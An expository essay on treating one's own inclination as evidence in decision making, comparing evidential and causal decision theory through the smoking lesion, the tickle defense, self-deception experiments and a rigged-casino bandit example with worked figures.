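# Treating One's Own Inclination as Evidence: Intent-Conditioned Choice and the Tickle Defense

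## Acts as causes and acts as signs

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose among acts whose results are uncertain. An agent's inclinations usually enter the reasoning as desires, which determine which results count as good. Sometimes they are also evidence. If a factor the agent cannot observe both produces the inclination and affects how the act turns out, an agent who notices the inclination learns something about that factor, and so about the likely result, before acting.

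Philosophers encountered this fact while arguing over whether rational agents should treat their own acts as evidence. Researchers in causal inference, the branch of statistics and computer science that separates effects from correlations, encountered it while writing rules for agents who know what they were about to do. Both discussions need two terms. An agent's inclination, I, is what the agent is about to do before reconsidering. The final act, A, is what the agent does after reconsidering. It may follow or override the inclination.

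### An afternoon nap

People in the first hours of a viral infection often get drowsy before they have any other symptom, so naps tend to come before fevers. The virus causes both. The nap is a sign of the virus and does nothing to cause the fever.

Suppose that 20 of 100 people carry a virus on a winter Sunday and will be ill on Monday whatever they do. Sixteen of the 20 carriers take a nap, as do 4 of the other 80 people. So 16 of the 20 people who nap fall ill (80%), compared with 4 of the 80 who don't (5%). A healthy Monday is worth 100 points and a sick one 0, and a nap adds 5 points because it is pleasant. One of the 100 is deciding whether to nap and knows only these figures.

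The two main schools of decision theory disagree about what this person should do. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, sets out their formulas for the case of two acts and two states of the world. Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the view that an agent should choose the act whose performance would be the best news. If D(S & A) is the desirability of doing A in state S, the value of an act is

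V(A) = D(S1 & A) × P(S1 | A) + D(S2 & A) × P(S2 | A)

where P(S1 | A) is the probability of the first state conditional on the act. With S1 as carrying the virus and S2 as not carrying it, the nap scores 5 × 0.8 + 105 × 0.2 = 25. Staying up scores 0 × 0.05 + 100 × 0.95 = 95. An agent who follows EDT stays up, and by a wide margin.

Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that an agent should choose the act with the best expected effects, and should not count the act as evidence about anything it cannot influence. Its formula differs in one respect. The probabilities of the states no longer depend on the act:

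D(S1 & A) × P(S1) + D(S2 & A) × P(S2)

Now the nap scores 5 × 0.2 + 105 × 0.8 = 85 and staying up scores 80. The difference is the five points of pleasure from the nap, which seems right, since staying awake does not get rid of a virus.

The causal formula requires care in choosing the states. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* opens with a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he will pass the exam or fail it, so he should not study. He mistakenly treats passing as already settled, when studying makes it more likely. The philosopher David Lewis blocked this mistake by requiring the states to be "dependency hypotheses", each of which fully specifies how the available acts would or would not influence the things the agent cares about. In the nap case, it is enough to divide people into carriers and non-carriers, because the nap does not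 affect who carries the virus.

### Observing a choice and imposing it

Causal-inference researchers make a similar distinction between two ways of collecting data. P(y | x) is the frequency of outcome y among people who chose x for themselves. P(y | do(x)) is the frequency of y that would result if someone imposed x on everybody, regardless of what they would have chosen. In the nap example, P(illness | nap) is 80%. If a host sends all 100 people to bed, 20 fall ill, so P(illness | do(nap)) is 20%.

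The difference between what an act causes and what it is a sign of matters whenever people learn from records of free choices. *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders* (Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl, 2015) describes physicians who prescribe an expensive drug mostly to their wealthier patients, not knowing that these patients would recover without it because they are better nourished. The physicians' records make the drug look more effective than it is. A randomized trial removes this error because it assigns the drug by coin flip, independently of wealth and diet.

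The records can even make the worse of two treatments look better. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, describe a clinic whose patients' ages are spread evenly on a scale from 0 to 1. Physicians give treatment 0 to everyone at or above 0.8 and treatment 1 to everyone younger. Under treatment 0, a patient recovers if their age is below 0.4. Treatment 1 is worse and lowers that limit, say, to 0.3. An observer who sees the treatments and recoveries but not the ages finds that nobody on treatment 0 recovers, while 37.5% of patients on treatment 1 do. Yet if the clinic gave everyone treatment 0, 40% would recover, against 30% if it gave everyone treatment 1. Treatment 0 has the worse record because physicians give it only to patients too old to benefit from either treatment.

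Age in the clinic, wealth in the physicians' offices and the virus on Sunday are all hidden common causes, which statisticians call unobserved confounders. Each influences both the choice and the outcome, but the observer does not see it.

### The diagram and the missing arrow

All the cases in later sections are variations on one diagram with four variables: the hidden factor U, the inclination I, the final act A and the outcome Y. An arrow means direct influence.

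U → I → A → Y, and also U → Y

In the Sunday example, U is the virus, I is whether the person is about to lie down, A is whether they lie down or stay up, and Y is how Monday goes. The virus affects Monday directly, but it affects the act only through the inclination. In ordinary records nobody stops to reconsider, so I and A always match, and no one can separate the evidence each provides. The diagram becomes useful once some people override what they were about to do.

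Suppose the telephone rings for half of the carriers and half of the non-carriers who are about to nap, and the call keeps them up. Of the 20 people with the inclination, 10 now nap and 10 do not. Eight people in each group carry the virus, so the probability of carrying it is 80% in both. Someone who already knows that a person was about to nap therefore learns nothing more about the virus from whether the person did nap.

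Philosophers call this relation screening off. One fact screens off a second from a third when, given the first, the second provides no further information about the third. Here the inclination screens off the act from the virus: P(U | I, A) = P(U | I). The idea goes back to Hans Reichenbach, who proposed in 1956 that when two simultaneous events are correlated and neither causes the other, an earlier common cause explains the correlation. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* explains, the two events are then uncorrelated once one conditions on whether the common cause was present. In the nap case, the agent does not need to know about the common cause itself. Knowing about a symptom of it is enough if the common cause affects the act only through that symptom. Some evidentialists base their reply to cases like the nap, known as the tickle defense,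 on this point.

The assumption that the virus affects the act only through the inclination can fail. Suppose the telephone rings for all 20 people who are about to nap, and the virus also makes its carriers reluctant to get up again. Of the 16 carriers, 12 let it ring and nap, while 4 get up. Of the 4 non-carriers, 1 naps and 3 get up. Among people with the same inclination, the probability of carrying the virus is now 12 in 13 (92%) for those who nap and 4 in 7 (57%) for those who get up. In the diagram, this is an extra arrow from U to A that bypasses I. Wherever that arrow exists, the act provides evidence that the inclination does not, so an agent who has taken full account of the urge can still learn bad news from the act.

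### Two causal rules

The last piece of notation, Y_a, lets us describe results that never happened. It stands for the outcome a person would get if they did a, with everything that a does not affect left as it is. Each person has one such value for every available act, though nobody ever sees more than one of them. For a person who does a, Y_a is the outcome Y they get. The population average of Y_a, E[Y_a], equals E[Y | do(a)], the average result of imposing a on everyone.

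With this notation, two rules for choosing take one line each.

The population-level causal rule: choose the act a that maximizes E[Y_a].

The intent-conditioned rule: choose the act a that maximizes E[Y_a | I = i], where i is one's own inclination.

Someone who follows the first rule picks the act that would do best in a randomized trial, while someone who follows the second picks the act that would do best among people who had the same intention. Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl published the second rule as the "regret decision criterion", and Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee now call it the "counterfactual decision criterion". It uses a quantity that statisticians know from the effect of treatment on the treated (ETT), the average effect of a treatment among those who would have chosen it themselves.

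On the original Sunday the two rules agree, because a nap adds five points for everybody. They can disagree only if the act works differently for different people and the inclination carries information about who is who. So change the story. A nap now helps carriers, who score 30 on Monday with one and 10 without, and it spoils the night's sleep of everyone else, who score 80 with one and 100 without. The average scores are:

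| Group | If they nap | If they stay up |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 people | 70 | 82 |
| The 20 who are about to nap | 40 | 28 |
| The 80 who are about to stay up | 77.5 | 95.5 |

Under the population-level rule, everyone should stay up, and the average is 82. Under the intent-conditioned rule, the 20 drowsy people should nap and the rest should stay up, which raises the average to 84.4. The drowsy people know only that they want to lie down, not whether they carry the virus, but using that inclination as evidence raises their own average by 12 points.

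Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee prove that the best policy that uses the inclination never does worse on average than the best policy that ignores it, because an agent who knows its inclination can still ignore it. When there is no hidden common cause, the two policies do equally well. In this example, the best policy is to follow the inclination, but that isn't always so. A later section describes a rigged casino in which gamblers do best by always going against their urges.

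The rule requires two average results for people who were about to nap, one if they nap and one if they stay up. The first is in the ordinary records. The second is harder to find because none of these people stayed up in those records. For the general case, Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl propose an experiment in which researchers interrupt people just before they act, write down what they were about to do, and only then assign them an act at random.

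### Two literatures and one question

The philosophical side took shape around 1980. Richard Jeffrey had laid out evidential decision theory in *The Logic of Decision* in 1965. Allan Gibbard and William Harper distinguished it from a causal rival in 1978, and Lewis published his own version of the causal theory in 1981. In the early 1980s Jeffrey and Ellery Eells argued that agents who know their own beliefs and desires can keep the evidential formula and still reach the causal theorists' answers. The statistical side began three decades later. In *The Curse of Free-will and the Paradox of Inevitable Regret*, Pearl (2010) raised a puzzle about students who learn that people with their preferences tend to choose the wrong school. The 2015 work on bandits turned the same kind of reasoning into a rule for learning algorithms.

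It is not obvious which school of decision theory that rule belongs to. As long as the diagram has no extra arrow,

E[Y | A = a, I = i] = E[Y_a | I = i]

The left side is what an evidential reasoner computes after noticing the urge, and the right side is an average of causal effects. The two are equal, so the advice is the same, and both evidential and causal decision theorists can claim the rule. A causal decision theorist can add that P(S1) in the causal formula was always the agent's own probability at the moment of choice, and that a sensible agent who notices the urge to nap raises it from 20% to 80%.

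Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, reads CDT more narrowly, as maximizing E[Y_a] over the population to which the agent belongs, which makes it the population-level rule. Sjölander proposes a third theory, "personal decision theory", in which agents maximize their own counterfactual utility, and suspects that some authors have meant this by CDT all along. The intent-conditioned rule falls between the two, since it takes the expectation over the people who share the agent's inclination instead of the whole population. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee classify the intent-conditioned rule as a kind of counterfactual reasoning, distinct from both observing and imposing.

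The equation fails once the extra arrow is added. For the drowsy people who heard the telephone, the probability of illness is 92% or 57% on the left side, depending on the act, and 80% for both acts on the right. Such cases can show whether an agent who conditions on an urge is reasoning evidentially, causally or in some third way. This assumes that an agent's own choice can count as an imposed act, which is disputed.

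## The smoking lesion: does noticing the craving settle the matter?

The best-known dispute about inclinations as evidence concerns a smoker. Much of it depends on whether a hidden lesion can affect whether the person smokes other than through the inclination to smoke.

The smoking lesion story goes back to the statistician Ronald Fisher, who argued in the late 1950s that the correlation between cigarettes and lung cancer did not prove that one caused the other. Some people's genes might give them both a taste for tobacco and a tendency to develop the disease. Smokers would then get lung cancer more often than other people even if smoking were harmless. Smoking does cause lung cancer, but philosophers still use Fisher's hypothesis as a stipulation in the thought experiment.

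In the smoking lesion problem, a lesion (or a gene, in some versions) tends to make people smoke and tends to give them cancer. Smoking itself has no effect on health. Someone who knows all this and would enjoy a cigarette is deciding whether to have one. They are better off smoking whether or not they have the lesion, so most philosophers conclude that they should smoke. The objection to evidential decision theory (EDT) is that an agent who follows it will apparently abstain, because smoking is a sign of the lesion.

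### The case in numbers

The numbers here are illustrative. One person in five has the lesion. A craving for cigarettes has probability 0.9 in people with the lesion and 0.1 in people without it. People with the craving smoke with probability 0.9, and people without it smoke with probability 0.1. Cancer has probability 0.8 with the lesion and 0.05 without. Smoking is worth 10 points and cancer costs 100. A population of 1,000 then divides as follows:

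| Group | Crave and smoke | Crave and abstain | No craving, smoke | No craving, abstain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lesion (200) | 162 | 18 | 2 | 18 |
| No lesion (800) | 72 | 8 | 72 | 648 |

The lesion is present in 164 of the 308 smokers (53%) and 36 of the 692 abstainers (5%). The risk of cancer is therefore 45% among smokers and 9% among abstainers. The evidential formula gives smoking a score of 10 − 44.9 = −34.9 and abstaining a score of −8.9. An agent who follows EDT and knows only these figures abstains, giving up a harmless pleasure because abstaining is evidence of not having the lesion.

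An agent who follows CDT puts the probability of the lesion at 20% whichever act they are considering, which makes the risk of cancer 20% too. Smoking scores −10 and abstaining −20, so this agent smokes.

### The tickle defense

Defenders of EDT begin by pointing out that the agent has more evidence than the population figures, since the agent can presumably tell whether they have a craving.

Suppose the agent notices a craving. Only the first two columns of the table then apply, and 180 of the 260 people in them have the lesion, so the agent's probability of having it is 69%. Smoking or abstaining doesn't change this probability. Of the people with the craving, 162 of the 234 who smoke have the lesion, as do 18 of the 26 who abstain, which is 69% in each group. The risk of cancer is 57% either way. Smoking scores −46.9 and abstaining −56.9, so an agent who follows EDT smokes.

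Noticing the craving more than triples the agent's probability of having the lesion, from 20% to 69%, and abstaining afterward doesn't lower it. The 5% figure for abstainers doesn't apply to this agent, because it came mostly from people who never wanted a cigarette. For people without the craving, the choice also leaves the probability unchanged, at 2.7% whether they smoke or not.

According to the tickle defense, the lesion promotes smoking by producing a craving, and once the agent notices it, the craving screens off the act from the lesion. The name comes from a thought experiment, recounted in Khan's *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (2023), about an agent who feels a tickle in the left little finger if and only if somebody has put a million dollars in a box. An agent who can feel the tickle doesn't need to treat their own choice as evidence of what is in the box.

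### Eells's general version

A hidden cause might have effects that are harder to notice than a craving, such as making a person slightly more optimistic about their health or slightly fonder of the company of smokers. Eells's version of the defense is meant to cover these cases too. He assumed that a common cause can lead a rational person to an act only by giving them beliefs and desires that make the act look best. On that assumption, once the agent has a full account of their own beliefs and desires, known as a metatickle, the act gives them no further evidence of the cause, just as if they had noticed a craving.

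Khan lays out the derivation. Let C be the common cause, T the metatickle, A the act and S the state of the world that the agent cares about, in this case having cancer. The cause works only through beliefs and desires, so once those are fixed its presence makes no difference to the act:

P(A | T, C) = P(A | T, not-C)

The agent knows their own beliefs and desires, so P(T) = 1, and T can drop out of the formula:

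P(A | C) = P(A | not-C)

Probabilistic independence runs both ways. If the cause says nothing about the act, the act says nothing about the cause:

P(C | A) = P(C | not-A)

It follows that the act carries no news about the state either:

P(S | A, T) = P(S | T)

The last step depends on a stipulation of the story, that smoking has no connection with cancer except through the common cause. Under that stipulation,

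P(S | A, T) = P(S | C, T) × P(C | A, T) + P(S | not-C, T) × P(not-C | A, T)

and every term on the right is the same for smoking as for abstaining. The evidential formula then uses the same probabilities for both acts, as the causal formula does, and the advice is to smoke.

The algebra is sound as long as both acts have nonzero probability. If the agent could work out from T what they were going to do, the other act would have probability zero, and anything conditional on it would be undefined. So Eells's agent has to know all their beliefs and desires and still be unsure how they will choose. Huttegger makes the related objection that Eells doesn't make clear whether T describes the attitudes the agent starts with or the ones they reach by thinking the problem through. Models of deliberation are meant to fill that gap.

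The philosophical argument depends mostly on the first equation. A decision depends on beliefs, desires and a rule for combining them, and a lesion might conceivably alter the rule. Eells considered this possibility and set it aside. In the passage Khan quotes, the agent believes that whatever made them rational, such as their training and genetic make-up, has an "overwhelming" influence on how they reason, and that the common cause's influence is negligible by comparison. That is plausible for an ordinary lesion, but it is an assumption about how lesions work and doesn't follow from probability theory.

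### A small leak

Suppose it fails slightly, so that among people with the craving, those with the lesion smoke with probability 0.95 and those without it with probability 0.85. This adds the extra arrow from the hidden factor to the act. Everything else stays the same.

Of the 180 people with both the lesion and the craving, 171 now smoke and 9 abstain. Of the 80 with the craving alone, 68 smoke and 12 abstain. An agent who has noticed the craving therefore has a 72% probability of having the lesion if they smoke (171 in 239) and 43% if they abstain (9 in 21). Smoking scores −48.7 and abstaining −37.1, so an agent who follows EDT abstains again, even after fully acknowledging the craving.

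How large does the gap have to be? Write p for the probability of the lesion given the craving and smoking, and q for its probability given the craving and abstaining. The lesion raises the risk of cancer by 0.75, from 0.05 to 0.8. Smoking has the higher evidential value when

10 − 100 × (0.05 + 0.75p) > −100 × (0.05 + 0.75q)

which simplifies to 10 > 75 × (p − q). An agent who follows EDT smokes only if the gap p − q is below 10/75, or about 0.133. In the leaky case it is 0.287, more than twice the limit.

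A much smaller leak would be enough to reverse EDT's advice. If people with the craving smoke 92% of the time with the lesion and 88% without it, the gap is 0.10 and EDT still favors smoking. At 93% and 87%, the gap is 0.16 and EDT favors abstaining. The advice therefore reverses when the two smoking rates differ by about five percentage points. Such a small difference matters because few people with the craving abstain, so it greatly changes the share of abstainers who have the lesion.

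The leak does not change what the causal rules choose. Among people with the craving, the lesion has probability 69%, and smoking adds ten points to each person's result whether or not they have the lesion. The intent-conditioned rule therefore favors smoking with or without the leak. With the leak, conditioning on the urge alone leads to a different choice than conditioning on both the urge and the act.

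An evidentialist can accept the result and defend it. People in the leaky population who crave and abstain get cancer less often than those who crave and smoke (37% against 59%), and on average they end up more than eleven points better off. A causal theorist will reply that they are better off because more of them lacked the lesion all along, and that each of them would have gained ten points by smoking. Both sides have the arithmetic right, but they disagree about which comparison matters to someone making a choice.

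### Lewis's partly rational agent

David Lewis argued in 1981 that someone may be rational enough to need advice without being ideally rational. Something besides their beliefs and desires may influence what they do, or they may be unable to tell how strong their beliefs and desires are until they see themselves act. Such people learn things about themselves from their choices that they could not learn by introspection. Lewis concluded that even if the tickle defense works for ideal agents, a general decision theory has to be causal.

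Even small errors in introspection can defeat the tickle defense. If people in the original table, with no leak, judge correctly 90% of the time whether they have the craving, and the craving still drives what they do whether or not they notice it, then 308 of 1,000 people believe they have it. Of these, 90 abstain, and about 67 of those 90 never had the craving, so abstaining is evidence that they misjudged themselves. Among people who believe they have the craving, the probability of the lesion is 67% if they smoke and 20% if they abstain, and EDT favors abstaining. At 99% accuracy, the two figures are 69% and 56%, and the gap is still slightly over the threshold. At 99.5% accuracy, the gap falls to about 0.07 and EDT favors smoking.

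The evidentialist can reply that these calculations describe people driven by urges they don't recognize. If the agent instead acts only on what they *believe* about their own cravings, that belief screens off the act as evidence of the lesion. This holds even when the belief is mistaken, so 90% accuracy serves the defense as well as perfect accuracy. This seems right, and it narrows Lewis's objection considerably. Poor self-knowledge undermines the tickle defense only when something in the agent's mind that they can't detect also influences the decision.

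Huttegger answers differently, arguing that the dispute concerns the best version of each theory. On a principle Huttegger takes from James Joyce, a fully rational decision is one an agent makes after taking in all available information, including information about themselves. Real people fall short of this because thinking takes time and effort, but they fall short of every other ideal in decision theory too. Huttegger concedes that the two theories still conflict for an agent who expects not to be fully effective, and Lewis's partly rational agent seems to be an example.

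It is less clear that the evidentialist is entitled to the principle. Take an agent in the original case who hasn't yet introspected and knows only the population figures. Abstaining without introspecting scores −8.9. If the agent does introspect, the tickle defense implies that they will smoke whether or not they find a craving, for an average score of −10. So an agent who follows EDT from the start would rather not introspect, and would give up a little over one point to avoid finding out what they want. Self-knowledge makes the evidentialist's choice agree with the causal theorist's, but EDT does not always recommend acquiring it, so the requirement of full information needs a justification other than EDT.

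People usually notice a craving without having to search for it. The difficulty is more serious for Eells's metatickle, which includes beliefs and desires that are much harder to notice than a wish for a cigarette.

### Does the case separate the theories at all?

Arif Ahmed, a philosopher who defends EDT, argues in *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014) that any realistic lesion would work on the desires and beliefs a person has before deciding, and that the person knows enough about those to make the choice itself uninformative. Ahmed's agent needs to know only whatever would otherwise make abstaining a good sign, whereas Eells's agent needs complete knowledge of their own mind. Ahmed looks elsewhere for realistic cases in which the theories recommend different choices, such as a prisoner's dilemma between two people who reason alike.

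The smoking lesion can separate the theories only if the lesion does something that the agent's prior beliefs and desires don't reveal. It might weaken people's resolve after they have decided, so that some who choose to abstain end up smoking anyway. But then their real choice is between trying to smoke and trying to abstain, and people with the lesion are no more likely than others with the same craving to try to smoke. Trying to smoke is therefore no further evidence of the lesion, and the tickle defense survives. The lesion might instead affect how people reason about the decision, for example by making them careless about risk or fond of certain arguments. Reaching the conclusion "I should smoke" would then itself be a symptom. Eells assumed that this doesn't happen, and it is the version of the case in which the objection to EDT is most likely to succeed.

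The LessWrong post *What's Wrong with Evidential Decision Theory?* defends EDT by looking at the agent's reasons. Not smoking is good news on average, because many nonsmokers dislike tobacco. But deciding not to smoke *in order to avoid cancer* is neutral news, because in the story people who enjoy smoking and quit fare just as badly as those who continue. The post uses a die to show that this is not paradoxical. Learning that a roll was even raises the probability of a four from one in six to one in three, but rolling a two guarantees an even number and rules out a four.

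The original table supports this, since the 26 people who crave and abstain have the lesion at the same rate as the smokers who crave. But the argument doesn't extend to the leaky case, where 43% of the people who resist the craving have the lesion, compared with 72% of those who give in. If the lesion makes people less responsive to health-related reasons, then abstaining for the sake of one's health is good news.

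In the comments on the post, one critic objects that EDT can't represent the difference between seeing and doing. Fast sprinters tend to wear gold medals, but putting on a medal won't make anybody faster. Another commenter answers that the decision to put on a medal is an event like any other, so an evidentialist can condition on it and find that it is unrelated to speed. Someone replies that anyone who writes down sensible axioms for such arbitrary decisions will reinvent the rules for do(a). If so, the two camps use the same mathematics for this case and are arguing about which theory it belongs to.

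A second post on the same subject, *Are causal decision theorists trying to outsmart conditional probabilities?*, proposes a test of whether people believe the figures they have accepted for the sake of argument. In its example, people who go to the doctor are more likely to be ill than people who stay at home, and critics sometimes say that an agent who follows EDT should therefore stay at home. The post argues that in every realistic version the correlation disappears once the person accounts for everything they already know, such as how they feel. The test for anyone who disagrees is to sit in the waiting room and see what odds they would accept on being ill. According to the post, many people who endorse the stated probabilities would probably refuse to bet on them.

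For the leaky lesion, the test requires that someone with the craving be willing to bet at 72% that they have the lesion if they light a cigarette, and at 43% if they put the packet away. A person who would bet at 69% either way doesn't believe in the leak, and for that person EDT and CDT both favor smoking. This probably explains much of people's confidence in the case as a counterexample. They accept the correlation, but they judge that the agent should smoke because they picture a situation in which the craving already accounts for it.

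### Cold water

How well people know their own motives is partly an empirical question. In *Causal versus diagnostic contingencies*, Quattrone and Tversky (1984) tested whether people would choose an act that indicated good fortune but could not cause it. Each of their 38 undergraduates held a forearm in circulating cold water, exercised, and then put the arm back in the water. Most people could stand the cold for only 30 or 40 seconds, according to PsyBlog's *Self-Deception In Psychology* (2023).

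Between the two immersions, the experimenters told the students a false story about hearts, as *Self-deception as self-signalling* (Mijović-Prelec and Prelec, 2010) describes. The study took place at a medical facility, and the students saw charts indicating that people with one inborn type of heart live longer than people with the other. The experimenters then told them that exercise changes a person's tolerance of cold water in a way that reveals their heart type. Some students heard that tolerance increases in people with the longer-lived type, and the rest heard that it decreases. After a minute on an exercise bike, the students went back to the water.

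Keeping an arm in the tank longer can't change the kind of heart a person has. Yet the students who believed that endurance was the good sign held out about 12 seconds longer on average than they had before, and those who believed the opposite pulled their arms out nearly 8 seconds sooner. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec describe the students as "cheating on their own diagnosis". Practice, numbness or a general wish to look tough can't explain the whole result, because the two groups changed in opposite directions.

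The experimenters also asked them whether they had tried to shift their tolerance. Of the 38, 29 said no, and about 60% of these concluded that they had the healthy kind of heart, according to the popular psychology site Exploring Your Mind. Among the nine who said yes, the figure was about 20%, or two people, according to Dinámicas Grupales, another popular site.

This is close to what the tickle defense predicts. A student who notices "I am holding on because I want a good result" has found the tickle, and most who found it took no comfort from the result. The students who didn't notice it, or wouldn't say so, kept treating the extra seconds as a medical finding. But this was only nine people, and if admitting the motive made no difference to the inference, a contrast at least this large would still occur by chance about one time in eight.

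The students are not necessarily evidentialists, either. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec model them as people who get two kinds of satisfaction from an act:

total utility = outcome utility + λ × diagnostic utility

Outcome utility covers the pain of the cold water. Diagnostic utility is the pleasure or distress of what the act reveals about oneself, and λ is the weight a person gives it. Like EDT, the model uses probabilities conditional on the act to calculate what the act reveals. But holding on does produce relief, at least in someone who doesn't see through the trick, so an agent who follows CDT and wants an hour's peace of mind could count that relief among the act's effects. The experiment bears more directly on self-knowledge, and there it favors Lewis, since about three quarters of the students denied a motive that the pattern of results suggests many of them had.

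Quattrone and Tversky drew the stronger conclusion that many of the deniers believed they had not tried to shift their tolerance and also believed, without being aware of it, that they had. Mele (1997), in *Real self-deception*, objects that the data don't require the second belief. A wish for good news, together with a belief about what would count as good news, could lead people to hold on longer without believing at any level that they were doing so deliberately. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec find this explanation too simple. In their view, whatever shifted the students' tolerance had to register both the natural stopping point and the faked one, because it was manufacturing evidence as well as interpreting it. This dispute matters little for the tickle defense, because on either account the motive influenced the act and the student couldn't take it into consideration. Lewis's partly rational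 agent is in the same situation.

Later experiments have found the same pattern. Fernbach, Hagmayer and Sloman (2014), in *Effort denial in self-deception*, gave women reason to think that their pain tolerance indicated how their skin would fare in the future. The women changed their tolerance in the favorable direction, but their ratings of their own effort indicated the opposite. A second experiment, which used a hidden-picture puzzle as a supposed test of self-control, gave similar results. The three psychologists propose that people divide their belief between two accounts of an act, one in which they freely chose it and another in which something outside their conscious control produced it. People who want good news put more weight on the second account, which allows them to treat the act as a symptom.

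In causal terms, such people intervene on their own behaviour and then treat it as an observation. The same team had tested this idea earlier, in *Self-deception requires vagueness* (Sloman, Fernbach and Hagmayer, 2010). They asked people to track dots as quickly as they could and told them that speed was a sign of either above-average or below-average intelligence. Over four experiments, people deceived themselves only when they received vague descriptions of how fast they had been, not when they received exact values. A clock in plain view of the water tank might therefore have produced more than nine admissions.

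## The rigged casino: doing the opposite of one's urge

In the smoking case, the two causal rules give the same advice whether or not the person has a craving. Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl invented a casino where the two rules give different advice, and where gamblers do best by playing the machine they don't want to play.

### The greedy casino

In the fuller version of the story that Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee tell, the slot machines stand in pairs, one blinking and noisy, the other quiet. A gambler walks up to machine 1 and either plays it or moves to its neighbor, machine 2. The owners have studied their customers and can predict the choice from whether the gambler is drunk and which machine is blinking. Sober gamblers are shy and choose the quiet machine, while drunk gamblers choose the blinking one. The gamblers don't know this about themselves. Half of them are drunk, and machine 1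 is the blinking one half the time, regardless of who arrives.

Sensors in the machines detect whether a gambler is drunk, and the owners set the chances of winning accordingly:

| Gambler's situation | Urge | Chance of winning on machine 1 | Chance of winning on machine 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sober, machine 1 quiet | Machine 1 | 10% | 50% |
| Sober, machine 1 blinking | Machine 2 | 50% | 10% |
| Drunk, machine 1 quiet | Machine 2 | 40% | 20% |
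| Drunk, machine 1 blinking | Machine 1 | 20% | 40% |

The four situations are equally common, and in each the gambler wants the machine that pays less. Gamblers who follow their urge win 10% of the time when sober and 20% when drunk, for an overall win rate of 15% on either machine.

The law requires slot machines to pay out at least 30% of the time, so state inspectors recruit gamblers from the floor and pay each of them to play a machine picked at random. These gamblers win (10 + 50 + 40 + 20)/4 = 30% of the time on machine 1, and they also win 30% of the time on machine 2. The casino passes the inspection, although its customers win half as often as the law was meant to ensure.

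Observed payouts are 0.15 for both machines and randomized payouts are 0.30 for both, so neither set of figures gives a reason to prefer one machine. A gambler who follows the population-level causal rule can therefore choose either, and wins 30% of the time.

A gambler who notices an urge to play machine 1 is either sober beside a machine that isn't blinking or drunk beside one that is, and the two cases are equally likely. Machine 1 would pay them (10 + 20)/2 = 15% of the time, and machine 2 would pay (50 + 40)/2 = 45%. For a gambler who wants machine 2, the figures are the same with the machines swapped. Under the intent-conditioned rule, every gambler therefore opposes the urge, and wins three times as often as by following it.

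The unwanted machine is the better one in every row of the payout table, so even someone who knew the table, the drink and the lights could not do better than 45%. The urge therefore provides all the information about the hidden factors needed to make the choice.

One reviewer for NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that published the paper, found the story hard to follow for a related reason. Real gamblers can see whether a machine is blinking and usually know whether they have been drinking, so they could beat the 30% rate without consulting their urges. That is true, so the story has to stipulate that its gamblers don't notice these facts or can't use them. But any influence that the casino can detect and the gambler can't could replace the drink and the lights.

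### Three rules, three answers

In the greedy casino, the two machines tie unless a gambler takes their own urge into account. Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl's second payout table, "Paradoxical Switching", keeps the same gamblers and urges, but the machines no longer tie and the evidence points in three directions.

| Gambler's situation | Urge | Chance of winning on machine 1 | Chance of winning on machine 2 |
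|---|---|---|---|
| Sober, machine 1 quiet | Machine 1 | 40% | 60% |
| Sober, machine 1 blinking | Machine 2 | 30% | 10% |
| Drunk, machine 1 quiet | Machine 2 | 30% | 20% |
| Drunk, machine 1 blinking | Machine 1 | 40% | 60% |

Someone who watches the floor sees people win 40% of the time on machine 1 and only 15% of the time on machine 2 (the average of 10% and 20%). Machine 1 looks far better, so an EDT agent who knows only these records and hasn't noticed an urge would play it.

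The inspectors would reach the opposite conclusion. When they assign machines at random, machine 1 pays out (40 + 30 + 30 + 40)/4 = 35% of the time and machine 2 pays out (60 + 10 + 20 + 60)/4 = 37.5% of the time, so the population-level causal rule favors machine 2 by a small margin.

The intent-conditioned rule compares the two machines separately for each urge. Gamblers who want machine 1 would win 40% of the time on it and 60% on machine 2, so they should play machine 2. Those who want machine 2 would win 15% of the time on it and 30% on machine 1, so they should play machine 1.

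| Rule | Payouts compared | Policy | Long-run rate of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play the machine with the better record | 0.40 and 0.15 | Always machine 1 | 0.35 |
| Population-level causal rule | 0.35 and 0.375 | Always machine 2 | 0.375 |
| Intent-conditioned rule | 0.60 and 0.40; 0.30 and 0.15 | Always switch | 0.45 |

A gambler who trusts the records and always plays machine 1 expects to win 40% of the time but wins only 35%. The 40% figure comes entirely from people who wanted machine 1. The gambler will want machine 2 half the time, and playing machine 1 then wins only 30% of the time. Always playing machine 1 still beats following one's urge, which wins (40 + 15)/2 = 27.5% of the time.

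The population-level rule does slightly better but leads to a similar mistake on half the plays. It sends people who want machine 2 to machine 2, where they win 15% of the time, because machine 2's high win rate for everyone else gives it the higher average. Neither machine is better for both groups, since each group wins more often on the machine it doesn't want.

### Learning what the other machine would have paid

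So far the calculations have used payout tables that only the owners have. To apply the intent-conditioned rule, a gambler in the Paradoxical Switching casino needs four average payouts. As with the nap, the records include only the averages for people who follow their urges. They leave out the average payout of machine 2 to people who want machine 1, and of machine 1 to people who want machine 2.

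When there are only two machines, the inspectors' results supply what is missing. The randomized payout of a machine is a weighted average over people with different urges:

E[Y_2] = E[Y_2 | I = 1] × P(I = 1) + E[Y_2 | I = 2] × P(I = 2)

The inspectors found a payout rate of 0.375 for machine 2. In the records, the rate is 0.15 for people who want machine 2 and play it, and each urge has probability 0.5. So 0.375 = 0.5x + 0.075, where x is the rate on machine 2 for people who want machine 1, and x = 0.60. Similarly, for machine 1, 0.35 = 0.20 + 0.5y, where y is the rate for people who want machine 2, and y = 0.30. Somebody who has watched the floor and read the inspectors' report can therefore work out that they should switch, even though nobody recorded any urges. According to the researchers' reply to the reviewers, Pearl first called this calculation an "algebraic trick" and later a "triumph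 of counterfactual analysis".

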